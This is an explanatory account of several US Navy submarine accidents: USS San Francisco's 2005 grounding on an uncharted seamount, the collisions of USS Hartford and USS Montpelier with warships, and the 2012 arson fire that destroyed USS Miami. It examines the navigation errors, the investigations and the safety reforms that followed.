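The submarine's own navigation team checks for hazards and plots a precise route inside the haven. The team picks a chart to steer by, then checks every other chart of the area and copies any hazards onto the chosen one. It also adds corrections from notices to mariners, bulletins that list newly reported dangers. The work is tedious, as one notice from February 2005 ran to 58 pages and covered hundreds of changes around the world. Five people, from the captain to the senior navigation technician, then review the plan and sign the charts.

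San Francisco's team navigated by E2202, a chart that shows the shape of the seabed using past soundings. The area ahead looked flat on it. A 1989 chart of the same waters, DMA 81023, had a dotted circle labeled "discolored water" close to the planned track. Water over a shallow bottom can look different from the surface, so a discolored patch in an area charted as 6,000 feet deep suggests that the chart has missed a shallow feature. The circle came from a 1963 sighting that was wrongly plotted about three miles south of the seamount.

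The navigation supervisor took chart 81023 out of a drawer, decided it was less detailed than E2202, and put it back. E2202 was more detailed, but according to Drew, it was the only chart of the area that did not show the hazard. The digital charts on the submarine's navigation computer also showed the hazard, but nobody on watch noticed it. Mooney told the investigator that he had never seen 81023 and hadn't asked whether there was another chart.

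Hamilton, writing a month before the report came out, said the crew was using chart 81023. McMichael had the report and is more likely to be right. The difference matters in judging the crew's mistake, because on McMichael's account they never had the warning in front of them while steering.

The subnote reached San Francisco two and a half days before the submarine sailed, although headquarters' own rule was three to five days. The assistant navigator had complained to headquarters that late subnotes left too little time for review. Mooney was uneasy about the route at first because he knew the Caroline Islands were a difficult area, but he later felt better because he would be in the middle of a wide haven "that didn't have any navigation hazards on it." The assistant navigator was reassured to hear that other submarines had used the track. Both men were treating the subnote as evidence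 that the water was safe, though it was never meant to be used that way.

### What the soundings showed

Mooney's orders for the night called for a position fix and a sounding every 15 minutes. At full speed, San Francisco covered more than eight nautical miles in that time. Its fathometer measured only the depth directly below, so the submarine could pass from deep water to a mountainside between two readings.

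At 06:45 the fathometer showed 4,992 feet of water beneath the keel, but the chart showed between 7,200 and 7,800 feet. No one noted the difference. Nearly 5,000 feet was plenty of room, but a gap of at least 2,200 feet meant that the chart, the fathometer or the submarine's estimate of its position was badly wrong. The position was probably fine, as San Francisco had good navigation equipment and, according to Hamilton, took a satellite fix shortly before the accident.

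The last sounding in the log, at 11:30, was 6,192 feet. Soundings had become shallower over the previous hour, but they agreed with the chart. Lieutenant Commander Bruce Carlton, the navigation officer, was directing the submarine while Mooney had lunch. Carlton wanted to get ahead of schedule before the afternoon's drills, so he increased to full speed and descended from 400 feet to 500. At 11:38 he decided to go to 525 feet. A junior officer recommended taking another sounding first, but Carlton did not think it was necessary.

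San Francisco hit the seamount at about 11:42, three minutes before the next routine sounding was due. McMichael puts the impact at 11:38, but an admiral's message the same day also gave 11:42. An extra sounding might not have helped, because at 11:38 the submarine was still about two nautical miles away, and Hamilton's Navy sources described the face of the seamount as nearly a sheer cliff.

Those sources also gave a more damning account of the final readings. They said the fathometer had shown less than 800 fathoms where the chart showed 1,000 (a fathom is six feet), and that the team had dismissed a long shallowing trend as instrument error caused by high speed. *CO Found Guilty* (2005), a newspaper report on Mooney's disciplinary hearing, also described a sounding minutes before the crash that did not match the charts. This conflicts with the 11:30 entry that McMichael took from the investigation.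 The logged figure is the better evidence, so the 06:45 reading, taken five hours before the crash, is the clearest warning the crew missed.

### A minute at 500 feet

The impact slowed San Francisco from full speed to about 4 knots almost instantly, throwing the people inside forward. In the officers' dining room, a cook flew over Mooney's shoulder into a television 10 feet away. In the control room, a quartermaster who had been watching the charts was thrown across the compartment and knocked out. The junior officer who had asked for the sounding was also unconscious.

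A senior enlisted man started an emergency blow, but the depth gauge did not move. The crash had torn large holes in the forward ballast tanks, so air could escape as the system pumped it in. The rear tanks were holding air, so the stern became lighter while the bow pointed down. The throttles had also shut, and the submarine briefly had no propulsion to drive it up.

San Francisco took close to a minute to start rising and was on the surface by 11:44. Damage-control parties soon reported that the pressure hull was intact, though this alone does not show how much SUBSAFE contributed to its survival. The reactor was undamaged.

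Petty Officer Joseph Ashley, a 24-year-old mechanic who looked after the submarine's diesel engine, had gone to the stern for a cigarette before lunch. The impact threw him about 20 feet and fractured his skull. A submarine carries a medic but no doctor, and the medic, James Akin, kept him alive through the night.

The next morning a helicopter hovered over the submarine while sailors cut away railings to get Ashley's stretcher through the passages and up to the top of the sail, but the hatch there did not open far enough. A surgeon came down by cable, but Ashley died at 13:11. The investigation described his injury as "inevitably fatal" and concluded that an earlier evacuation would not have saved him.

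The Navy's first statements mentioned only 23 other injured sailors because they left out those who could still stand watch. Marine Link's *USS San Francisco Investigation Completed* (2005), which carried the Navy's announcement of the findings, gave the figure as 97. The injuries ranged from bruises to dislocated shoulders. Sixty-eight sailors received treatment on board and 29 at the naval hospital on Guam, which kept three of them overnight.

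### Keeping the submarine afloat

The submarine was still in danger after it surfaced, because the forward tanks were leaking air and the bow would sink if they filled with water. The best account of the return journey comes from two messages reposted in *What Really Happened?* (2005) and attributed to Rear Admiral Paul F. Sullivan, who had sat on the Greeneville court and by then commanded the Pacific submarine force. The messages are probably genuine. Kennedy (2006), in *Bubblehead's USS San Francisco Grounding Posts*, pointed out that the flooding they describe matched how low the bow sat when the submarine entered harbour, and quoted a New York Times article naming Sullivan as the author.

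According to the messages, the crew kept the bow up with a low-pressure blower, which pushes air into the ballast tanks while the submarine is surfaced. It ran continuously all the way to Guam. NAVSEA engineers sent the crew a procedure for using the diesel engine to blow air into the tanks if the blower broke down.

San Francisco traveled at about 8 knots. On the evening of 9 January the weather worsened, and Mooney moved the lookouts inside and shut the hatches because the submarine had too little spare buoyancy to risk taking in water from above. It reached Guam the following afternoon, nearly 53 hours after the crash, and needed two tugs to moor because the damaged bow made it hard to steer. The Navy later gave medals or letters of commendation to 20 of the crew.

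It was clear in dry dock that the crash had shattered three of the four forward ballast tanks and smashed the sonar dome and the large sonar sphere behind it. It had also buckled a bulkhead, or internal wall, at the front of the submarine.

The Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Sub had charts to avoid crash, Navy concludes* quoted a preliminary estimate of $88 million for repairs. Workers on Guam first fitted a temporary steel dome about 20 feet high so San Francisco could sail to a larger shipyard. Local reports collected in MaritimeQuest's *USS San Francisco SSN-711* (2005) put the cost at $11 million by May, with another $7.5 million of work to come.

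For the permanent repair, the Navy replaced San Francisco's bow with one cut from USS Honolulu, a submarine that was about to retire. The transplanted section weighed more than a million pounds. Honolulu was four years younger, but refuelling and overhauling it would have cost an estimated $170 million. San Francisco had been refuelled a few years earlier, and its new bow would cost an estimated $79 million. San Francisco returned to sea in 2009 and made its last deployment in 2016.

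### The dispute over responsibility

In its report, the Navy blamed the crew for poor planning, because the navigation team had relied on one chart when others on board showed the hazard. It also faulted Mooney for crossing the area at maximum speed without extra precautions, such as posting more people to help with navigation, setting limits on speed and depth, or ordering more frequent soundings.

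Vice Admiral Jonathan Greenert, commander of the Seventh Fleet, removed Mooney from command in February and gave him a letter of reprimand. Six other crew members were punished in March. Greenert wrote that it was "difficult to conclude absolutely that grounding could have been avoided," but he was surer that a more careful crew would have had a less severe accident. The energy of an impact depends on the square of the speed, so at half the speed San Francisco would have hit with a quarter of the energy.

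Mooney accepted full responsibility. Ashley's father, Daniel, a Navy veteran, forgave him and put much of the blame on headquarters. He told the Associated Press that if senior commanders had corrected the subnote, "the accident would've never happened and my son would still be alive."

The subnote came late and sent San Francisco through the area of the seamount. Drew reported that the officer who prepared it had used only chart E2202. Some of San Francisco's officers said that they and others had thought headquarters checked its routes more thoroughly than it did. They also said it was common to take the best-looking chart and run down the middle of the track.

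The officers who heard the disciplinary cases rejected the late subnote as a defence. If the crew had too little time, Mooney could have asked for more. The haven was also 40 miles wide, which left plenty of room to go around a hazard that the crew knew about. Navy rules make the captain and crew solely responsible for the submarine's safety, in part because a submarine in wartime must operate without help from shore. This rule is sensible for deciding who must check the charts, but headquarters may still have contributed to the accident.

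It is hard to judge how large a part headquarters played. McMichael found that the Navy had blacked out nearly everything about how headquarters prepared and approved the subnote, along with most of the investigator's opinions on headquarters' performance. The crew's mistakes seem larger partly because the information about them is public.

An inspection in January 2004, soon after Mooney took command, found that San Francisco's crew was not properly using the fathometer's warning system or the electronic navigation system. According to Drew, the squadron on Guam, which supervised the submarine between deployments, did nothing to make sure that the crew had fixed the problems found in inspections that year.

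Other critics focused on the chartmakers. Wright, DiBiase and Harvey (2009), in *Case study*, a teaching document on professional ethics in mapping, noted that the 1989 chart had never been revised. After the Cold War, the area was a low priority for new surveys. When the Navy began basing submarines on Guam in 2002, it was concentrating its charting on the coasts of the Middle East. A 1999 satellite image showed a probable seamount in the area of the collision, rising to within 100 feet of the surface. The US Geological Survey had the image, but the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes the military's charts, did not know about the seamount.

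The Navy's report cleared the agency of blame. In its favour, nobody could have surveyed the whole Pacific, and submariners knew that the Carolines were poorly charted. Its defence is weaker on E2202, the chart that submariners preferred. The agency's other charts had carried the discoloured-water warning for years, and adding it to E2202 would have required no new survey. The report itself said that such charts should show all critical hazards in future.

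The crew still had the last and best chance to avoid the accident, because they had the warning in a drawer and a sounding that differed from the charted depth by thousands of feet. But the checks that should have caught their mistake were weaker than they seemed. Headquarters had planned the route from the same chart that the crew used to plot their course and judge their soundings, so the checks were not independent. Greeneville's periscope search had been a weak check on its sonar picture for the same reason.

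### The 2007 manual and the safe operating envelope

In February 2005 the chart agency issued a notice marking the seamount, and the Navy started briefing submarine captains on the accident. The New York Times' *Nuclear Sub Missed Warning Signs Before Crash, Navy Says* (2005) quoted a Pacific Fleet spokesman as saying that captains should keep "a skeptical attitude" towards charts. In July the agency agreed with the Navy's oceanographers and two civilian research bodies to improve maps of the ocean floor, partly by recovering depth measurements from about 1,800 old expeditions.

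Two more lasting changes came in 2007. *Command Investigation of the Apparent Striking of a Submerged Object* (Cavanaugh, 2021) describes both in its account of USS Connecticut, which hit an uncharted feature in 2021 despite them. The first was the Submarine Operations Manual, which brought together navigation guidance that the Navy had spread across several documents.

Under the edition in force in 2021, the navigator must brief the watch officers and navigation team on the plan within three days of starting an ocean voyage. The navigator should consider the age and quality of the survey behind a chart, and should take the slope of the seabed and the distance to hazards into account when choosing the time between position fixes. In water shallower than 1,000 fathoms, the quartermaster should report any measured depth that differs from the charted depth by more than 10 percent. San Francisco's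 06:45 reading differed from the charted depth by about 30 percent, but it was taken in water deeper than 1,000 fathoms.

The second change was the safe operating envelope, a set of depth and speed limits. The officer of the deck can change depth and speed within those limits without asking the captain, but needs permission to go beyond them. In 2005 Carlton increased speed and went deeper while Mooney was at lunch, and Mooney had not set any limits that would have required Carlton to ask first.

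Each envelope comes with two soundings that must trigger action. Both measure the water beneath the keel. The yellow sounding is the reading the submarine would get at its maximum permitted depth over the shallowest place in the area. The red sounding is the least water the crew may accept beneath the keel, and is set at half the yellow sounding or 100 fathoms, whichever is less:

yellow sounding = shallowest charted depth − maximum operating depth

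red sounding = half the yellow sounding or 100 fathoms, whichever is less

Suppose the shallowest charted depth in an area is 400 fathoms and the captain allows the submarine to go down to 100 fathoms. The yellow sounding is 400 − 100 = 300 fathoms. Half of that is 150, which is more than 100, so the red sounding is 100 fathoms.

If the chart is right and the submarine is where its crew thinks it is, the fathometer should never show less than 300 fathoms. A smaller reading means the chart, the position, the depth or the instrument is wrong. The manual sets out what to do from the yellow sounding onwards. At the red sounding, the submarine is too close to the bottom and the officer of the deck has to act at once.

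The calculation depends on the charted depth of 400 fathoms being correct. If the chart is missing a seamount whose peak is 50 fathoms below the surface, the calculation with the true depth would be 50 − 100 = −50 fathoms. A negative result means the submarine cannot pass over the seamount at that depth, and the captain would mark the area as off limits. But the captain doesn't know about the seamount, so the yellow sounding stays at 300 fathoms and the submarine may head straight towards it.

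The red sounding in this example would be 100 fathoms for any charted depth of 300 fathoms or more, so a moderate error in the chart would not change it. Whether 100 fathoms leaves enough time to react depends on how steeply the real seabed rises. If it rises one yard for every two yards forward, a submarine at 33 knots and 100 fathoms would pass from the yellow sounding to the red in about 43 seconds and hit the slope about 21 seconds later. At 10 knots, it would have more than two minutes between the two soundings and over a minute after that. A low speed limit therefore helps even when the chart is wrong. This assumes that someone is watching the fathometer continuously. With a sounding every 15 minutes, the submarine could pass both limits and hit the seamount between readings.

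By the same calculation, San Francisco's yellow sounding would have been about 912 fathoms, because the submarine was at 525 feet, or about 88 fathoms, in an area with a shallowest charted depth of 1,000 fathoms. The 06:45 reading of 832 fathoms would have required the crew to act, unless Mooney had drawn the envelope to include the shallower water around the islands. The 11:30 reading of 1,032 fathoms would not have raised an alarm.

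## USS Hartford and USS Montpelier collide with warships, 2009 and 2012

The safe operating envelope does not prevent collisions with ships. On 20 March 2009, the attack submarine USS Hartford collided with the amphibious transport ship USS New Orleans in the Strait of Hormuz. On 13 October 2012, another attack submarine, USS Montpelier, collided with the cruiser USS San Jacinto off the coast of Florida. Nobody died in either accident.

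Hartford was travelling at periscope depth, and Montpelier had just risen to that depth. The top of a submarine's sail is then only a few feet below the surface, so a passing ship can hit it. The ship's crew may see nothing of the submarine except a thin mast.

### Crossing the strait

Hartford was near the end of a five-month deployment and had been at sea for 63 days. It was heading for Jebel Ali, its last port call before going home to Groton, Connecticut. Scutro (2009), in *Admiral*, reported a talk about the collision by Vice Admiral Jay Donnelly, the submarine force commander. Donnelly said the crew had just finished an intense period of operations and "everybody let down their guard" for the crossing, which was one of the hardest parts of the deployment. The strait is less than 60 miles across and full of tankers.

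Much of what the public knows about the next hour comes from *Sub crew caused Hartford collision*, an article in The Day, a Connecticut newspaper that obtained a heavily redacted copy of the Navy's investigation. The captain, Commander Ryan Brookhart, had not prepared a comprehensive plan for the crossing and was not in the control room during it. Investigators counted about 30 tactical errors in the hour before the collision.

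### A contact matched to the wrong ship

Hartford's crew tracked New Orleans for 50 minutes before hitting it. According to Jean's *Submariners going back to basics*, Donnelly said in the same talk that the crew had confused New Orleans with another ship. Hartford was receiving signals from the automatic identification system, which ships use to broadcast their identity and position by radio. One signal came from an outbound ship on the same bearing as New Orleans, and the crew tried to fit the sound of New Orleans to that signal.

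The mistake was tempting because a ship's broadcast gives its position, while passive sonar gives only a direction. But two ships on the same bearing can be at very different distances. If one is 2 nautical miles away and the other 8, and each has a crossing speed of 10 knots relative to the submarine, the near ship's bearing changes by about 4.8 degrees a minute and the far ship's by about 1.2. To match the near ship's rate, the far ship would need a crossing speed of 40 knots, which few ships could manage.

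A crew that measures the bearing rate correctly can therefore catch a false match. Hartford's crew misread the rate. The Day reported that they noticed a ship at close range, recorded it as farther away than it was and did not recognise it as a warship. The officer in charge did not look through the periscope, which could have given a separate check. A search in the dark, at about 1 a.m. according to StrategyPage's *Submarines* (2009), might not have been conclusive, but it would have taken very little effort at a depth where the periscope was usable.

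Donnelly argued that more or better technology would not have helped, because the crew already knew that New Orleans and another ship were nearby. That is a good argument against blaming the sonar, but it is less convincing about the equipment that combines and displays the information, since a screen that flagged an impossible match might have made someone look again. Jean also reported that the many functions the Navy had added to its periscopes had raised questions about how much training their operators needed.

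### How Hartford's crew stood watch

The sonar operators chatted for most of the hour before the collision, and their supervisor often left his station. One sailor entered a false contact "for amusement" so that he could use up all his sonar trackers, the functions that follow individual sounds.

Investigators also described habits that predated the collision. Sailors steering the submarine slouched with one hand on the controls and sometimes took their shoes off. Someone had installed stereo speakers in the radio room. Five men were known to nod off on watch, and nobody had disciplined them. Two of them were on watch during the collision, although investigators found no evidence that they were asleep.

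Most of the headlines were about the navigator's iPod. The Register's *iPod implicated in US attack sub prang* (2010) portrayed him as listening to music when he should have been looking out for ships, and Raw Story (2009) described him as on duty. The Day gives a more specific and more believable account, that he was taking an exam in the officers' dining room, where he would not have been tracking contacts. It would still have been sensible to postpone the exam and have him in the control room for such a difficult crossing.

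The shoes and speakers did not cause the error in New Orleans's plotted position, but investigators thought they mattered because they made it look as though Hartford's leaders tolerated low standards, which discouraged sailors from questioning one another's work. That may be true, but it is hard to test after an accident. An equally close investigation of a submarine with a clean record might find similar behavior. The conversation in the sonar room and the missing supervisor are better evidence because they directly affected the job that went wrong.

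Admiral John Harvey, who endorsed the report as head of US Fleet Forces Command, wrote that correcting "any one of nearly 30 tactical and watchstander errors" could have prevented the collision. This is probably too strong, because some of Hartford's errors probably made no difference, just as the neglected contact chart probably made none on Greeneville. Correcting certain others, such as the misread bearing rate, could have been enough to prevent the collision.

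### The damage to Hartford and New Orleans

Hartford's sail struck the hull of New Orleans. When Brookhart reached the control room after the collision alarm sounded, the bow planes had stopped working and the periscopes would not rise. Fuel was leaking in the machinery room. The crew surfaced about 3,000 yards from New Orleans and needed wedges and a portable hydraulic jack to reach the top of the damaged sail.

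The collision tore the sail partly off the hull. According to StrategyPage, the repairs included a hull patch and work on the sail and bow planes. *Commander of sub that collided with ship is relieved of duty* (Clayton, 2009) reported that the nuclear propulsion system was undamaged. Fifteen of Hartford's sailors had minor injuries and went straight back to work.

The collision tore a 16-by-18-foot hole in the side of New Orleans and opened two ballast tanks and a fuel tank, spilling 25,000 gallons of diesel into the strait. Both vessels reached Bahrain.

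Repairs to New Orleans cost $2.3 million. For Hartford, The Day reported $102.6 million "so far", Raw Story estimated $100 million, and The Register, relaying Navy Times, gave $86.9 million. On any of these figures, the submarine was damaged much more than the ship, the opposite of what happened to Greeneville and the Ehime Maru.

The Navy found that New Orleans "bears no fault". It removed Brookhart from command in April, before the investigation had finished, and later removed the chief of the boat, Hartford's senior enlisted man. It also punished several other crew members. Brookhart's temporary replacement, Commander Chris Harkins, had commanded Montpelier.

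### Montpelier comes up ahead of a cruiser

The 2012 collision happened while the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman was training for deployment. Montpelier played the attacker, and San Jacinto was one of two ships assigned to protect the carrier. HeraldNet's *Navy* described the roles and the main findings from a redacted report, which the Navy released more than a year after news organisations requested it.

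At about 3:30 p.m., the officer of the watch on San Jacinto saw Montpelier rise to periscope depth less than 250 yards ahead, according to gCaptain, a shipping news site. The cruiser's crew tried to reverse but could not stop the ship in time. Even at 10 knots, a ship covers 250 yards in about 45 seconds.

When the people on watch in Montpelier realised how close the cruiser San Jacinto was, the captain, Commander Thomas Winter, ordered "emergency deep", an immediate dive to get underneath a ship. The dive takes time, and Montpelier was still shallow enough for San Jacinto to hit it.

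Nobody was injured, and both vessels left under their own power. The Navy's announcement, carried by DVIDS (2012), a military news service, also said that Montpelier's propulsion plant was unaffected. The sonar dome in San Jacinto's bow lost all pressure. Defense Industry Daily said the submarine looked surprisingly good in photographs, but warned that the Navy would have to be very sure of the hull before taking it deep again. A dent that hardly matters on the surface can weaken a hull under pressure.

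The cost is uncertain. In The National Interest, *'Sir, a U.S. Nuclear Submarine and Cruiser Collided'* put the damage at $43 million, but *'Human Error' Caused a Navy Nuclear Attack Submarine to Smash* put the repairs at $81 million. The lower figure may have been an early estimate or have left out some of the work.

### Who was at fault in the exercise

Fleet Forces Command opened two inquiries on 15 October. Maritime Professional's *Recent Warship Collision Investigators Named* (2012) reported that Rear Admiral Ann Phillips would lead the command investigation, while a separate safety board reviewed the collision.

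The Navy announced its main findings in January 2013, when it removed Winter from command. *USS Montpelier Commanding Officer Relieved of Duty Following October Collision* (The Maritime Executive, 2013) reports that the Navy found the principal cause to be human error, poor teamwork by Montpelier's watch team and Winter's failure to follow established procedures at periscope depth. The Navy also found contributing factors at the headquarters that controlled the vessels.

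San Jacinto was supposed to be defending the carrier against submarines, but its crew was not fully focused on that task. HeraldNet reported that the crew's distractions included involvement in the carrier's flight operations, which had a higher priority. A crew concentrating on the submarine exercise might have located Montpelier earlier and warned it or kept clear.

That doesn't make the cruiser's crew equally responsible. They were following the priorities they had been given, and a submarine has to find a clear place to come up. The exercise planners were also partly at fault. An attacking submarine has good reason to stay hidden and get close to its target, so the planners had to work out how to keep the vessels apart when the crews lost track of each other.

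The investigation faulted the chain of command for failing to plan the exercise properly. In his endorsement, Admiral Bill Gortney, who had succeeded Harvey at Fleet Forces Command, wrote that safety should be the first priority of any exercise and ingrained in the Navy, but added, "Regrettably, it is not."

### Undetected, or detected and misjudged?

Like Greeneville's crew, Hartford's crew detected the other vessel long before the collision but misjudged where it was. Better sonar helps a crew that can't hear a ship, but both of these crews misinterpreted what they heard.

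| | Greeneville, 2001 | Hartford, 2009 | Montpelier, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the crew detected the other vessel | About 70 minutes before the collision | At least 50 minutes before | Unclear from published accounts |
| What they got wrong | Thought it was distant and moving away | Matched it to another ship and placed it too far away | Realised too late how close it was |
| Periscope search | Too short, and missed the ship | Officer in charge did not look | Captain did not follow periscope-depth procedures |

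Montpelier is harder to classify. HeraldNet describes watchstanders realising how close they were to San Jacinto, which suggests that they already knew about the cruiser and had misjudged its distance, though they may have only just discovered it. The finding of poor teamwork fits either explanation, because teamwork can fail both in searching for a ship and in analysing one that sonar has already detected. Misjudgement seems somewhat more likely, since Montpelier's crew knew they were operating against a carrier and its escorts.

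Greeneville and Hartford, the two submarines whose crews certainly misjudged a contact, had very different captains. Waddle ran Greeneville's control room himself, and his officers were reluctant to interrupt him. Brookhart was not in Hartford's control room. Ronald Steed, a retired captain who had commanded a submarine squadron at Groton, told The Day that a decisive captain can leave sailors dependent on him, while a more collaborative crew may falter when one person has to decide. His first point fits Greeneville well. Hartford's problem was more basic, because its sailors had neither a captain directing them nor the habit of correcting one another.

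### Why the changes after 2001 did not prevent these collisions

After the Greeneville collision, the Navy introduced regular tactical examinations for every crew and used the collision as a case study for submarine officers. Both changes should have applied to Hartford and Montpelier. The new rules on civilian visitors were not relevant to either accident.

The examinations probably added less protection than they seemed to, because the reform mainly affected submarines that, like Greeneville, were not preparing to deploy. Hartford was on deployment when it collided, and Montpelier had returned from deployment in February 2012, so both should have faced an examination even under the old system. A crew could also pass and then perform badly months later.

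The basic rules for going to periscope depth also predated the Greeneville collision. In testimony carried by PBS (2001), Rear Admiral Charles Griffiths said existing procedures required the officer of the deck to report to the captain, so that the captain fully understood what the officer knew about nearby ships. The NTSB included failure to follow periscope-depth procedures in its probable cause for Greeneville, and the Navy reached a similar finding about Montpelier 11 years later. In both cases the Navy already had suitable rules, but nobody made sure the crew followed them.

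The published findings on Hartford and Montpelier do not explain why the lessons of 2001 did not last. In Hartford's case, the investigator's instructions may partly explain this omission. The U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the Facts and Circumstances Surrounding the Collision* (2010) includes the order appointing Captain Craig Kleint the day after the accident. Under the order, he had to examine matters such as the vessels' tracks, the crew's qualifications, the sonar and the captain's whereabouts, and determine any fault. He could add other relevant matters, but the order did not require him to assess earlier reforms. The Navy extended his deadline from 6 April to 27 April.

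Donnelly ordered a review of submarine collisions since 2001 to find common themes. Harvey recommended adding the Hartford collision to the courses for future captains and executive officers, much the same remedy that the Navy had adopted after the Greeneville accident. He also recommended reviewing what submarines had to do before deployment, which suggests that he doubted whether the existing checks were good enough.

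Steed had seen a new captain change a submarine's culture within six months. "Where he's strong, they're strong," he said, and where the captain is vulnerable, the crew may be too. An examination might therefore soon be out of date, since an inspector who passed a crew under one captain would know much less about how it would behave under the next.

An earlier Hartford accident also followed a warning that did not lead to sufficient correction. In July 2002, a navigation expert warned that the submarine's team needed to improve how it set up turns and logged positions, according to *Report Details How USS Hartford Failed To Steer Clear Of Danger* (Hamilton, 2004). Fifteen months later, navigation mistakes and an equipment failure put Hartford aground off Sardinia, causing more than $9 million in damage. The captain and navigator had joined only weeks before the submarine left for the Mediterranean.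 Most of the people involved had probably moved on by 2009, so the grounding is weak evidence about Brookhart's crew.

Mark Paradies argued in 2009 that the Navy should stop treating each accident as one captain's failure. His blog post, *USS Hartford / USS New Orleans Collision*, suggested that Greeneville, San Francisco and Hartford might belong to a pattern with deeper causes. The blog belongs to a company that sells accident-investigation methods, so he had a commercial interest in deeper investigations, but the similarities between the accidents support him. Replacing Waddle after the Greeneville accident could not teach Hartford's crew to measure a bearing rate, nor could replacing Brookhart after Hartford's collision improve the planning of Montpelier's exercise.

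The reforms may still have helped despite this pattern. American submarines went to periscope depth many times between 2001 and 2012 without hitting anything, and nobody knows how many collisions the extra examinations and case studies prevented. To find out, the Navy would need to compare the number of collisions and near misses with how often crews came up among other ships.

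## USS Miami is lost to a shipyard fire, 2012

On 23 May 2012, less than five months before Montpelier's collision, a shipyard painter set fire to some rags aboard the attack submarine USS Miami because he wanted to go home. Miami was in dry dock at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Kittery, Maine, for a 20-month overhaul. The fire, a hazard SUBSAFE does not cover, burned through the night and wrecked the forward part of the submarine. Nobody died, but the Navy eventually decided to scrap Miami.

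### A fire in an empty cabin

The painter, a civilian named Casey Fury, found a bag of rags in an empty living area and lit it with a cigarette lighter. According to Firehouse's *Navy Ship Blaze Prompts Questions on Lessons Learned* (2020), he then returned to his workspace to wait for the alarm. NAVSEA's *Naval Vessel Historical Evaluation* (2014) places the fire's origin in a stateroom, or sleeping cabin, on the second deck.

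FirstNet Maine's *U.S.S. Miami Shipboard (Submarine) Fire*, a case study of emergency communications, gives a timeline of the fire. Fury lit the rags at 17:30, and alarms alerted the crew and the shipyard's fire department within minutes. Heat and smoke kept firefighters from finding the source until 18:50. At 22:00 the incident commander asked every fire department within 100 miles for people and cylinders of breathing air. By 22:30 he had enough of both to fight the fire properly.

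Accounts differ on when the fire ended. The shipyard's first findings, which gCaptain published, put the end at 03:30. A spokeswoman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *7 hurt fighting fire on nuclear submarine; cause of blaze unknown* (2012) said officials declared it out at 06:45. The earlier time may be when firefighters put out the flames and the later one when they finished checking for hot spots.

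By then the fire had damaged the crew's living quarters, the command and control spaces and the torpedo room. There were no weapons on board. The reactor had been off for about two months, and the fire did not reach the propulsion spaces.

### Why it took so long to put out

Firefighters could not break windows or cut through the roof to let out heat and smoke, as they can in a house, because Miami had a thick steel hull. According to HeraldNet's *Extent of fire damage to Navy submarine not yet clear*, the hull held in the heat, and smoke poured from the same few hatches firefighters had to enter through. Shipyard workers had also cut holes in the submarine for the overhaul, and these let in fresh air that fed the fire. Insulation, lockers and cabinets provided plenty of fuel.

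The smoke also explains the call for air cylinders. If each cylinder lasts half an hour, keeping just two firefighters at the fire for 10 hours takes 40 of them, and the firefighters use part of each one climbing in and out.

For two periods of about an hour, nobody was putting water on the flames, according to Navy Times' *Navy investigators cite complacency in submarine Miami fire* (2014). Poor communication was part of the problem. The Navy's command investigation, quoted by FirstNet Maine, found that firefighters and the crew's damage-control centre had no effective radio or other device in common. The visiting firefighters had no shared names for the spaces inside a submarine, so the incident commander used a whiteboard and drawings. He was directing more than 100 people from 26 departments, most of whom had never been to the shipyard.

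Responsibility for fighting the fire was split between the submarine's crew, the shipyard's fire department and the departments of nearby towns. In a separate report, U.S. Fleet Forces Command said the Navy had not made the roles of its own authorities clear. Someone ordered firefighters from the submarine base at Groton, who knew how to fight this kind of fire, to turn back, but the order was overruled. Officials also discussed giving up and flooding the dry dock.

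Investigators said the shipyard's firefighters did not know Miami's layout and that nobody had required them to qualify in fighting fires aboard ships. Brian Tapley, the shipyard's fire chief at the time, disagreed. He said his firefighters walked through submarines every month, practised dragging hoses through them and had never failed a drill. Both accounts could be true, since a team can pass routine drills without practising for a fire that fills half a submarine with smoke and lasts all night.

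The morning after the fire, Rear Admiral Richard Breckenridge, who commanded the submarine group at Groton, said that five firefighters and two crew members had minor injuries. This probably understated the harm. FirstNet Maine counted eight injured and many more with heat exhaustion. KANW's *Man who set fire to Navy submarine sentenced to 17 years* (2013) reported that Eric Hardy, a shipyard firefighter, was seriously injured while helping a colleague who was falling down a ladder. Hardy told the court that other colleagues had been trapped for a time and that he did not know how they got out.

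### The condition of a submarine in overhaul

At sea, a submarine's whole crew is close to any fire. They drill with the fixed firefighting equipment on board, and they can shut doors and hatches to confine the smoke and cut off the fire's air.

An overhaul removes most of these protections. Temporary hoses and cables run through doorways and hatches, so nobody can shut them quickly. Workers remove some of the firefighting equipment and disconnect more. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Catastrophic Mishap* described how major repair work compromises a ship's watertight integrity and its fire boundaries, the walls and doors meant to stop a fire from spreading. The work also brings flammable materials aboard. Most of the crew are elsewhere, especially in the evening, and those who remain rely on temporary equipment they know less well.

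Once the shipyard opened Miami up for its overhaul, the submarine's SUBSAFE certificate no longer matched its condition, and the Navy would not certify it again until after the work was finished. For the 20 months in between, the Navy had no comparably strict system for showing that Miami was safe in its actual condition.

The crew's qualifications had a similar gap. The U.S. Navy's *Major Fires Review* (2021), which examined 15 fires and fire-safety failures between 2008 and 2020, found that training prepared sailors well for fires at sea but not for a fire in port with only the duty section, the part of the crew whose turn it is to stay aboard. As an overhaul goes on, more time passes since the crew's last certification, and more of its certified members move on to other jobs.

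### Blaming the arsonist or the preparations

At first nobody knew that the fire was a crime. In June the shipyard announced that it had begun in a vacuum cleaner stored in an unoccupied space. The Center for Public Integrity's *Vacuum cleaner sucks $440 million from Navy* presented this explanation as fact. The mistake is understandable, because the fire had spread to some vacuum cleaners by the time the crew discovered it.

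On 16 June Fury set a second fire, apparently with alcohol wipes, in the cradle supporting Miami in the dry dock. It did little damage. He later admitted setting both fires and pleaded guilty to two counts of arson. In March 2013 a federal judge sentenced him to 205 months in prison, just over 17 years, and ordered him to pay $400 million in restitution. Thomas Delahanty, the US attorney, told NHPR that the second fire weighed heavily because Fury knew by then what the first had done (*USS Miami arsonist sentenced to 17 years in federal prison*, 2013).

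NAVSEA's *2014 Final Investigation Report on USS MIAMI Fire in 2012* (Hilarides and McCoy, 2014) attributed the fire's severity to the arson and to the response time lost because of it. The report also found that the Navy had developed a "cultural blindspot". The Navy had worked hard to prevent shipyard fires, and as they became rarer and smaller, it stopped imagining a large one. The Fleet Forces report called this complacency. Its investigators estimated that the Navy had a fire of this size about every five years and would keep having them unless it changed.

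Arson made the fire harder to catch because Fury chose a space where nobody was watching. During welding, a worker with an extinguisher should be standing nearby to watch for fires. But the alarms sounded within minutes, and most of the delay came afterwards, while firefighters searched for the source, tried to talk to one another and waited for air. They would have faced the same difficulties with an accidental fire in the same empty cabin.

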